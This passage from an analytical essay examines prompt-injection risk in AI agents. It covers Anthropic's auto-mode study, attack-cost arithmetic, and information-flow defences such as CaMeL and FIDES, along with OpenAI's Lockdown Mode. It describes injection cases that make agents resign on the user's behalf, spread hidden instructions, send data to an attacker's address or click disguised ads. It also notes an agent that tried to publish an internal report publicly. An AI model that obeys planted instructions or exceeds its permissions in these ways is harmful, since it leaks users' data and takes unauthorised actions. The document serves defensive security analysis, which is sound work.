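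A vendor who takes this view doesn't have to stop every attack. OpenAI says it wants to keep raising the cost of attacking Atlas, and if the cost gets high enough, most criminals will look for easier victims. Other branches of engineering have long worked this way. Willison (2025) reposted a comment pointing out that process engineers expect people on a production line to make mistakes and design the line to catch those mistakes. By that standard, it is unreasonable for programmers to insist on components that never fail, because most engineers have never had them.

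It would be odd to demand perfection from an agent when the person it replaces isn't perfect. But the refund example is convincing largely because refunds are limited. If workers could refund any amount, the company would care much more about how gullible they were.

### People against the classifier

Anthropic has compared auto mode with the human reviewers it replaces. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything, but they seem to have stopped reading the permission prompts.

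For a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, and the vendor recorded each tester's decision. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

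| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89.0%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

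These testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer might read more carefully if the command would run on her employer's database. But the extra care is unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points. For the kind of command in the study, auto mode is clearly better than asking people to approve one action after another.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 on a scale from 0 to 10. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

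This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm.

Neither comparison measures resistance to a determined attacker. In the experiment, nobody chose the dangerous command for its ability to get past the classifier, and an attacker would avoid anything clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the flagged sessions involved an attacker. The harm in those sessions may have come mostly from the agent's own mistakes, like one that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public website. Catching one such mistake doesn't make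 the next one harder to catch, but an attacker who fails will try something else.

Willison (2026) makes the same distinction in his response to the study, and worries more about prompt injection than about agents accidentally deleting the wrong files. He also points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### What the comparison with people leaves out

The Economist has argued that AI companies should learn from Victorian engineers, who built everything stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison (2025) agrees with much of this but thinks the approach fails for security, where "99% is a failing grade". Weak spots in iron occur by accident, but an attacker deliberately searches for the 1% of attacks that work.

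Treating 99% as a failing grade is too strict as a general rule. Fraudsters also choose their attempts, but banks tolerate imperfect fraud controls because they can limit spending on a card and often recover the money. Whether 99% is good enough depends on how far the damage from the other 1% can be limited or reversed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to social engineering misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can reduce, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the vendor can fix. It says the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that people should accept agents falling for scams because humans do too. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, gave some support to the claim about responsibility when he compared prompt injection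 to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said everyone needed to understand responsible usage. Willison doubted that ordinary users had ever learned to avoid viruses.

The criticism is fair when applied to OpenAI's advice for Atlas users, but less fair when applied to its customer service example, where the employer's software limits the damage. A technical cause also doesn't make the comparison with employees wrong. If a trained model and a trained employee each failed once in a thousand attacks, the cause would matter little to the victim, but the way each one fails would matter.

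*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) says people have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop when something feels wrong. A fast-food worker who receives a strange request can ask the boss, whereas an LLM tends to just decide. People's defences fail too. Schneier and Raghavan recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their staff.

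Vendors can train agents to check with the user when they find a suspicious instruction. Before OpenAI's update, a planted email made the Atlas agent resign on the user's behalf. After the update, the agent detected the email and asked the user what to do. But asking only helps if the user pays attention, and Anthropic's study suggests that people who answer such questions all day mostly don't.

A second difference is that one attack may work on every copy of an agent. In July 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which hidden instructions in one document could get Copilot to copy them into the next. The researcher who found it had given Microsoft 144 days to work on a fix, but there was still no defence against the whole class of attack. Identical copies also help the defender, since one update can protect every customer at once, but it can't help customers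 whose data has already been stolen.

Outside researchers also questioned whether finding and fixing attacks is enough. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Until there are clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow, he thinks it is reasonable to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users.

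### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A long period without a disaster can make a risky system look safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when people in an organisation break their own safety rules so often that they no longer notice. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had design flaws in the O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) applied the idea to computer security.

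Johann Rehberger, who later reported the attack on auto mode, applied it to LLMs in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes. Companies let a model's output trigger consequential actions even when an attacker may have influenced it. Usually nothing bad happens, and they relax their precautions or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

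Anthropic's Claude Code team is a useful test of this argument. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that in the product's early days she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused permission. Thariq Shihipar said he could no longer remember approving prompts. So far, this sounds like what Rehberger describes.

But Wu also explained how the team came to trust its automated code reviewer. At first, people reviewed every change. Over more than six months, they stopped reviewing certain files because the automated reviewer was catching every problem there. When a change caused an incident, the team added it to the tests that later versions of the reviewer had to pass. Anthropic also had outsiders attack auto mode. The team was looking for failures rather than assuming that things would be fine because they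 were fine last time.

Rehberger's argument shows why an uneventful year is poor evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that auto mode is unsafe. Willison predicted a Challenger-style disaster involving coding agents in 2026. If the year ends without one, the defences may have held, or capable attackers may not have tried very hard.

### The same rate in two organisations

The number of thefts a customer can expect in a year depends on three things:

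expected thefts = exposures × success rate × share of hijacks that reach private data

Suppose a small museum uses our mail assistant to answer questions about opening hours, while a law firm uses it for mail about unannounced mergers. Here an exposure is one malicious email that the assistant reads, and a hijack is an attack that takes control of the assistant. The numbers in the table are invented.

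| | Museum | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails per year | 200 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of hijacks that reach private data | 5% | 80% |
| Expected thefts per year | 0.05 | 8 |
| Cost of each theft | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $100 | $4 million |

The vendor could truthfully quote both customers the same 0.5% failure rate, even though the museum can expect one theft in 20 years and the law firm one every six or seven weeks.

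To cut its expected loss to $10,000 a year through a better model alone, the law firm would need an attack success rate of about 1 in 80,000. Using the same calculation as before (3 divided by the number of attempts), a test would need about 240,000 independent attempts with no successes to support that figure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

So far, the example assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate and don't adapt. Suppose instead that one attacker keeps trying to steal the law firm's data. Each email has a 0.4% chance of success (0.5% × 80%). If the attempts are independent, 100 emails give the attacker a 33% chance of at least one theft.

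A more patient attacker would test emails in private until one worked half the time, like the restructuring email in OpenAI's example. The first copy that reaches the law firm then has a 40% chance of stealing data. If the attacker sends it to 1,000 similar firms, the expected number of thefts is 400, compared with 4 at the tested rate. The vendor's 0.5% may still be the correct average for the attacks in its test, but that average includes weak attacks that this attacker would discard.

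Real firms have different settings and filters, and the vendor might block the email before it reached all of them, so 400 is probably too high. The museum faces little risk even from the improved email, since one copy has a 2.5% chance of stealing something worth $2,000, an expected loss of $50.

### When a rate is enough

The museum can rely on a measured failure rate because it can tolerate the worst case. A customer with more to lose needs a limit that holds even when the model is fooled, like the cap on refunds. Data theft has no natural cap, because one message can leak a whole mailbox, so the customer has to limit what the agent can reach. Willison drew a similar lesson from the auto mode results and resolved to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

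A failure rate is also easier to accept if the customer will notice an attack in time to respond. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C advises organisations to log what the model reads, writes and does, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and the failed attempts may reveal them. Logging should help the law firm catch someone who sends it 100 emails, but it helps much less against someone who practised elsewhere and sends only one. A copied mailbox is also harder to notice than a strange payment on a bank statement, because the mailbox looks the same afterwards.

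Noticing an attack is most useful when the victim can undo the damage. A bank can often reverse a payment, a programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, and the law firm can change a stolen password. But once news of a merger leaks, the firm can't make it secret again. On the scale Anthropic used to grade its flagged sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, and leaking a company's entire source code, an example of irreversible harm, scores 10.

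Whether a failure rate is good enough also depends on what the customer would otherwise do. For a programmer who approves every prompt without reading it, or who would otherwise turn the prompts off, auto mode is an improvement even if it misses 11% of dangerous commands. The law firm has other choices. It could do without the assistant, and David C says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. It could also follow Schneier's advice for the drive-through window and use a narrow agent that passes anything unusual to a person. Or it could keep the assistant and have the mail server reject messages to addresses the partners haven't approved. If mail were the only way for data to leave the firm, the 0.5% would then still measure how often the assistant might be fooled, but no longer how often the firm would lose data to outsiders.

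## What can a system guarantee when the model itself can be tricked?

A mail server that accepts only approved recipients will block a message to anyone else, even if an attacker has tricked the assistant into sending it. Researchers have begun to build whole agents on this principle, using ordinary software outside the model to enforce the rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, write that recent work has converged on this strategy, and they name five systems that use it. An attacker can't get past such rules just by finding better wording, but may still be able to make the agent do harmful things that the rules don't forbid.

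### Integrity and confidentiality

Each run of our mail assistant has three inputs:

- r is the user's request, which the system trusts.
- u is the untrusted content, meaning everything an outsider could have written, such as the morning's new mail.
- s is the private data, such as the bank statements elsewhere in the mailbox.

Let A(r, u, s) be the consequential actions the assistant takes, with all their details, such as who receives each message. Integrity requires that, for the same request and the same private data, any two versions of the untrusted content lead to the same actions:

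A(r, u, s) = A(r, u′, s) for all r, s, u and u′

A stranger can then write anything at all, and the assistant will still send the same messages to the same people.

Let O(r, u, s) be everything an attacker can observe, such as the messages that arrive in the attacker's own mailbox. Confidentiality requires that changing the private data makes no difference to it:

O(r, u, s) = O(r, u, s′) for all r, u, s and s′

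If the attacker would see exactly the same thing whatever the bank statements contained, the attacker can't learn anything about them.

The words "for all" make these properties guarantees rather than rates. Computer scientists call such properties noninterference, and the ideas are much older than LLMs. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that keep information between queries, takes its notions of confidentiality and integrity from two classic computer security models, Bell–LaPadula and Biba respectively.

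Integrity and confidentiality can fail separately. A stranger who gets the assistant to delete the user's mail has broken integrity but learned nothing. An assistant that mentions a confidential sales figure in a reply to the wrong colleague has broken confidentiality, even if nobody attacked it.

### Why useful agents break both rules

An assistant can violate both integrity and confidentiality while doing exactly what the user wants. Suppose the user asks it to accept any invitations for Thursday that fit the calendar. It violates integrity because the messages it sends depend on invitations that outsiders wrote. It also violates confidentiality because each acceptance tells the sender that the user is free at that hour.

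Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that strict noninterference is too restrictive for agents. Once an agent had read anything private, it would in effect be forbidden from using any tool that writes where outsiders can see. A mail assistant, for example, couldn't send mail after opening the mailbox.

Practical systems therefore enforce policies, which allow some flows of information and forbid the rest. The usual method is information-flow control. The system attaches labels to data, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

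- A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted sources alone determined the choice of action and its details.
- Information may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel has permission to read that information.

The policy on actions alone still lets private data reach new people, but only when the user's own request sends it there. A stranger can still make the assistant send messages under the policy on readers alone, but only to people who could already read the contents. A system that enforces both policies gives the strongest protection, and it can also relax their details. For example, the policy on actions might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow its text to draw on a web search.

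Users sometimes want to share data with someone the policy doesn't allow to read it, for instance by sending bank statements to a new accountant. Researchers call this deliberate release declassification. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes it as a way to make necessary exceptions to noninterference explicit and auditable.

Somebody has to write those exceptions for each task, and Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, treats this as a reason to look for a different definition. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. In a computer-checked proof, Dongol shows that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an attacker could misuse as soon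 as it first reads untrusted content. The basic theorem covers runs that end, and it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It also doesn't rule out a plan that leaks by itself, since the imaginary agent would leak too.

### How CaMeL handles a request

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to split the assistant into two models. A privileged model would take the user's requests and use the tools, and a quarantined model would read untrusted text but have no tools.

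Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells the paper's main example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which will find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
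2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and contains no LLM, runs the program. It fetches the notes and records where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. That model can return an answer but can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, along with a record that it came from the notes. The privileged model never sees the contents of the variable.
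5. Before sending the document, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small piece of code that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and decides whether to allow the call.

Suppose a stranger adds text to the notes telling the assistant to collect bank statements and send them out. An ordinary agent might do it. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the text, and that model cannot search for anything. The program has no step that touches bank statements, and nothing in the notes can add one.

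But the stranger can steal a private document without adding a step, because the program already sends the document to whatever address comes out of the notes. If the added text gets the quarantined model to return the stranger's address, the program runs exactly as written and sends the document there. Willison's original proposal had this gap, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding it.

In Willison's version, the policy prevents this by letting the interpreter send mail only to trusted addresses. An address taken from the notes counts as trusted only if it matches one the user has already approved, so Bob's real address passes if he is among the approved contacts. If the address doesn't match, the system stops and asks the user.

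Even then, the stranger could change the document's name in the notes so that Bob receives a different file. If the policy checks only the recipient, Bob could receive a file he should never see. A policy that also checks whether Bob may read the file would prevent this, but he could still receive the wrong file from among those he is allowed to read, because the system guarantees only what the policy specifies.

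Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as that an agent must close every security ticket it opens. CaMeL also detects a violation only when the program reaches the forbidden step, by which time the program may have used a lot of resources. Their extension converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks the map before anything runs. The map treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so the check can reject some safe programs.

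The CaMeL paper claims "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the paper also acknowledges that the system lacks a formal treatment. The claim therefore rests on an argument about how the parts fit together and on the quality of their code.

### How FIDES decides one step at a time

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program without having read the notes. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planning model choose one action at a time and see some of the results.

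FIDES compares labels to decide what to show the planner. If a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the planner opens the variable, the whole conversation takes on the untrusted label, and the policies block the consequential tools. This restriction is close to the rule that David C of the NCSC found attractive, which cuts an LLM's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

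In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. If the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planner needs a way to determine whether there is one. FIDES can use an isolated model to check and restrict its answer to yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't put instructions in it. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and time into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

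FIDES also calculates who may read a text that draws on several sources. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without any attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco the second. Anything the agent writes after reading both could contain parts of either, so its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

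{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't answer Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, his name would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. It has 97 simulated user tasks, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack, and 36 attacker goals. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, an older model. The task figures come from runs without an attack.

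| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When FIDES ran without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables and then continuing the task. As with CaMeL, keeping the planner away from the attacker's text isn't enough without a policy.

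The zeros reflect the researchers' own review of the results. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers judged that none was real. They explain that the benchmark sometimes counted actions that the system had blocked or that the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing private. They appropriately conclude only that the system stopped every attack that violated its policies.

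The researchers used a single fixed style of attack. That would be poor evidence of security if the defence were only a model trained to resist injections, but it matters less here because a more persuasive email can't get around a working policy check. The test mostly shows that the researchers implemented the check correctly. It would still be worth hiring an adaptive attacker to look for mislabelled data and gaps in the policies.

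### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They ask instead what useful agents developers can build if they give up on agents that can do anything.

All their answers follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe. For example, it must not contain a link that leaks private data. They describe six ways to achieve some of this.

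| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of a message that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
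| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference | Change the value behind the reference |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

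The safest pattern, the action selector, is also the least flexible. A customer service bot built this way can send people a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings, but it can't read a complaint and decide what to do about it. Map-reduce is more flexible. If the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, an isolated model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be misclassified and sent to the accounts department, but its author could achieve the same thing by submitting a fake invoice.

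For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern. With plan-then-execute, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss makes a plan to read the calendar and write to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't change the address, but it can change everything in the message, so the boss might receive a schedule that a stranger made up.

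### Agents that operate a screen

These designs work best when each tool call has a clear meaning. For example, a policy can check the recipient in a request to send an email. Checks are harder when an agent uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because it requests a click at a certain point, and the same click might log the user in or delete a file.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a program in advance that covers everything that might appear there. An isolated model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the program, such as whether a login page is showing, and the answers determine which branch runs. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half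 of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

The design guarantees that the agent will take only actions that the planner wrote down. The researchers report that the protected agent retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28.4%, on the first attempt. The higher figure is useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. But the comparison is a little unfair to the protected agent, because the unprotected one probably wouldn't repeat all its successes either.

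The researchers also report an improvement of up to 19% for a small open-source model, UITars, but they seem to be comparing the protected version's best of three attempts with a single attempt by the unprotected version. On first attempts across the full benchmark, the protected version completed about 22% of tasks and the unprotected version 24.4%.

An attacker can also steer the program into the wrong branch. Many programs include a step that dismisses cookie notices. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the isolated model may return the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website without doing anything outside its program. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and checking with a second model, and their attacks got past both. They had left out CaMeL's policies because policies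 can't be used to separate good clicks from bad ones, and they expect any defence against this kind of steering to be probabilistic. A full guarantee is therefore hardest to give for browser and desktop agents, which vendors now sell widely.

### From research to products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. In the post's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, one of which contains instructions to publish a file of passwords. Even if the model is completely fooled and reads the file, the file's "private" label then applies to the whole conversation, so the system refuses to post a public comment.

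Microsoft also worked with GitHub, which it owns, to label the data that agents fetch from GitHub and to build policy checks into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. An agent that has read both a public issue and a private repository can't post anything publicly without review. Microsoft says that such a post would complete the lethal trifecta. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without interruption. Restricting public posting only when the other two conditions are present interferes less with the agent's work than a permanent ban would.

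Users have to switch the feature on in Copilot CLI, and it covers only selected GitHub tools. Developers also have to opt in to FIDES in Agent Framework. An ordinary assistant bought from either company may not have these protections.

### What the guarantees assume

The labels must be right. Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If our mail assistant's developer forgot to label the tool that reads email, the system would treat a stranger's message as trusted and the bank statements as public. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether they would prefer a stricter default. GitHub labels everything in a private repository as trusted, which is convenient, but an employee may paste in a customer's bug report, and that would be labeled trusted too.

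Costa and colleagues mention that a classifier could correct the labels, for example by marking a document as trusted once a scan finds no injection, but they warn against diluting the guarantee. If an attacker fooled the classifier, the system would treat the document's contents as trusted, and the protection would again depend on how often the classifier is fooled.

Someone also has to write the policies and get them right. CaMeL's developers concede that users would have to specify and maintain them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still has trouble with Amazon's system for managing permissions and that asking ordinary users to think about policies makes him "deeply nervous". A policy can also be coded correctly but allow too much, like the list of approved web domains that failed to protect Superhuman's customers.

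The enforcing software must catch every tool call and pass on every label correctly. Mathematical proof can help with this, but existing proofs are limited in scope. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the theorem behind FIDES applies to one agent loop with a fixed structure, not to the arbitrary programs that agents write and run. The theorem also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

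These designs trust the user's request, so they don't help if the user pastes an attacker's text into it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note this limitation for plan-then-execute. Claude Opus 5.5 may be more easily fooled by pasted text than other models, which would make it a poor choice of planner.

Both CaMeL and Microsoft's products can ask the user to approve an action that a policy blocks, and a user who approves carelessly, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did, cancels the guarantee. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Microsoft tries to reduce this risk by asking less often and showing more information when it does ask, including who would gain access to the data. That should help, because Anthropic's testers grew less careful as the prompts went on. A customer who needs a guarantee should configure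 the system to refuse blocked actions without asking, at least for the most sensitive data.

Information can also leak without anyone sending it. Suppose the assistant replies to a stranger only if the user's calendar is free. The reply may contain nothing private, but the stranger learns something about the calendar from whether it arrives. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what an observer can infer from its choice of actions. They also leave out side channels such as the timing of messages and the size of network packets. Each such leak is usually small, so a thief would need a great many to steal a whole mailbox, but far fewer to steal a short password. The yes-or-no answers that FIDES can let through also add up, since a hundred of them can carry a hundred bits.

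Finally, a stranger can still lie to the user, since none of these designs checks whether a summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the isolated model to produce an empty summary, and the system would deliver it. If the user believes the lie about the accountant's new address and asks the system to send the bank statements there, the policy on actions allows it because the request comes from a trusted source. The policy on readers would still block it unless the user approves an exception, which a misled user probably will.

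### Do the guarantees cost too much?

People want agents because agents can respond to things their users didn't foresee, and these designs restrict that ability. A user who tells the assistant to deal with whatever emails came in overnight is asking it to choose its actions based on what strangers wrote. The restriction seems to make agents less useful. Averaged over the four AgentDojo environments, GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks as an ordinary agent and 50% under FIDES with policy checks. A buyer might reasonably prefer a well-trained model with a low attack success rate to a secure one that fails half its tasks.

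But the loss of 34 percentage points has two causes, which call for different responses. About 24 points were lost before Costa and colleagues turned on the policy checks. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, mixed up their names or failed to use the isolated model. A better planner makes fewer such mistakes. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES without policy checks came within about 6 points of the ordinary agent. Current models are far more capable than o1, so this part of the loss has probably shrunk further, but only testing can show whether it has disappeared.

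The other 10 points or so are harder to recover, because the policies are meant to block some tasks. Several of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Costa and colleagues classified every task by whether its sequence of actions depends on data the agent finds along the way. The sequence doesn't depend on such data in 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks, but the share is only about 57% for banking and Slack. FIDES with a perfect model should complete all the tasks in this group. Some of the others may still succeed, for instance if a yes-or-no answer is enough, but better models can't remove the conflict between following instructions from an untrusted source and being protected from them.

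How much task success the checks take away also depends heavily on the agent's design. Adding policy checks to an ordinary agent cut its success on Slack tasks from 93% to 20%, because the agent read something untrusted early on and lost most of its tools. FIDES, with the same kind of checks, completed 48%. On travel tasks, the ordinary agent with checks completed 73% and FIDES 41%, because most of those tasks used tools that are safe even after the agent has read untrusted text. A developer who knows which tasks an agent will mostly do can choose the design that suits them.

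Foerster and colleagues reply that many tasks depend less on unexpected data than people assume, since a good planner can foresee most of what will appear on a screen. Their low success rate on first attempts suggests that this claim is still largely unproven. They also admit that some tasks in their benchmark don't depend on such data at all, which makes the benchmark an easy test of the claim. Protection also increased token use in their tests. The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used about 30 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

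Microsoft makes a different argument, that guarantees can make an agent more useful. Companies now limit risk by having people approve consequential actions, which slows the agent and tires the reviewers. If a policy can show that a reply contains only information the recipient is allowed to read, nobody needs to approve it. The argument is right for customers who would otherwise insist on approvals, but it won't persuade those who have already turned them off.

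Whether the guarantee justifies the loss of usefulness therefore depends on what the customer would do without it. The museum can tolerate an occasional theft, so almost any loss of usefulness is too much. The law firm can't sensibly use the ordinary assistant at all, so it wouldn't be giving up the 84%. It could let a system like FIDES handle requests whose steps are clear in advance, such as sending a named document to a named client, and have a person deal with whatever came in overnight.

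## How have rules that block outgoing data held up?

CaMeL and FIDES track private data through every step of a task. A much simpler design leaves the agent unchanged and uses ordinary code to block any outgoing request to a destination that isn't on an approved list.

Such a check lets a developer guarantee that every request passing through it goes to an approved destination, whatever any email contains. The guarantee is partial because data may still leave by an unchecked route or be sent on from an approved destination. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of theft in products from some of the largest vendors, and in most cases the code worked as its developers had written it.

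### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presented Lockdown Mode as an optional setting "for higher-risk users". OpenAI first offered it to organisations, then began rolling it out to free and paid personal accounts in June.

When ChatGPT opens a live web page, it sends a request to a server that an attacker may own, and the address it requests can contain private data. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so it can open one without contacting the owner. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the other restrictions:

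- ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- Deep research and agent mode don't work at all.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, access the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though it can still work on files the user uploads.
- On personal accounts, ChatGPT loses live access to outside services, and can't make changes in connected apps, wherever this would conflict with the mode's protections.

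Search results may also be out of date or missing. ChatGPT would lose most of its usefulness for someone who mainly uses it to book travel or compare current prices. The mode protects only against data theft, and OpenAI warns again that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads.

Willison welcomed the mode but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do "not provide robust protection" against a sufficiently determined data thief. He later added a comment from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, who said the mode was "not meant for everyone". Stuckey said it was for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and that for them losing the features was worthwhile.

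Stuckey's comment is compatible with Willison's inference. If the default settings already blocked every such request, nobody would gain anything by giving up agent mode. The default settings do have protections, including some against theft through web addresses, and the inference doesn't show how often they fail. Stuckey may well be right that most people are better off with the features. But an attacker who plants instructions on a public web page doesn't choose victims by their risk profile, and users can't weigh the trade-off properly without knowing how often the default protections fail.

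OpenAI has also become more cautious in describing Lockdown Mode. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's February explanation, which referred to "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker. On its current help page, OpenAI refers to "limiting" such requests and says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", citing apps that remain switched on, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and undiscovered techniques.

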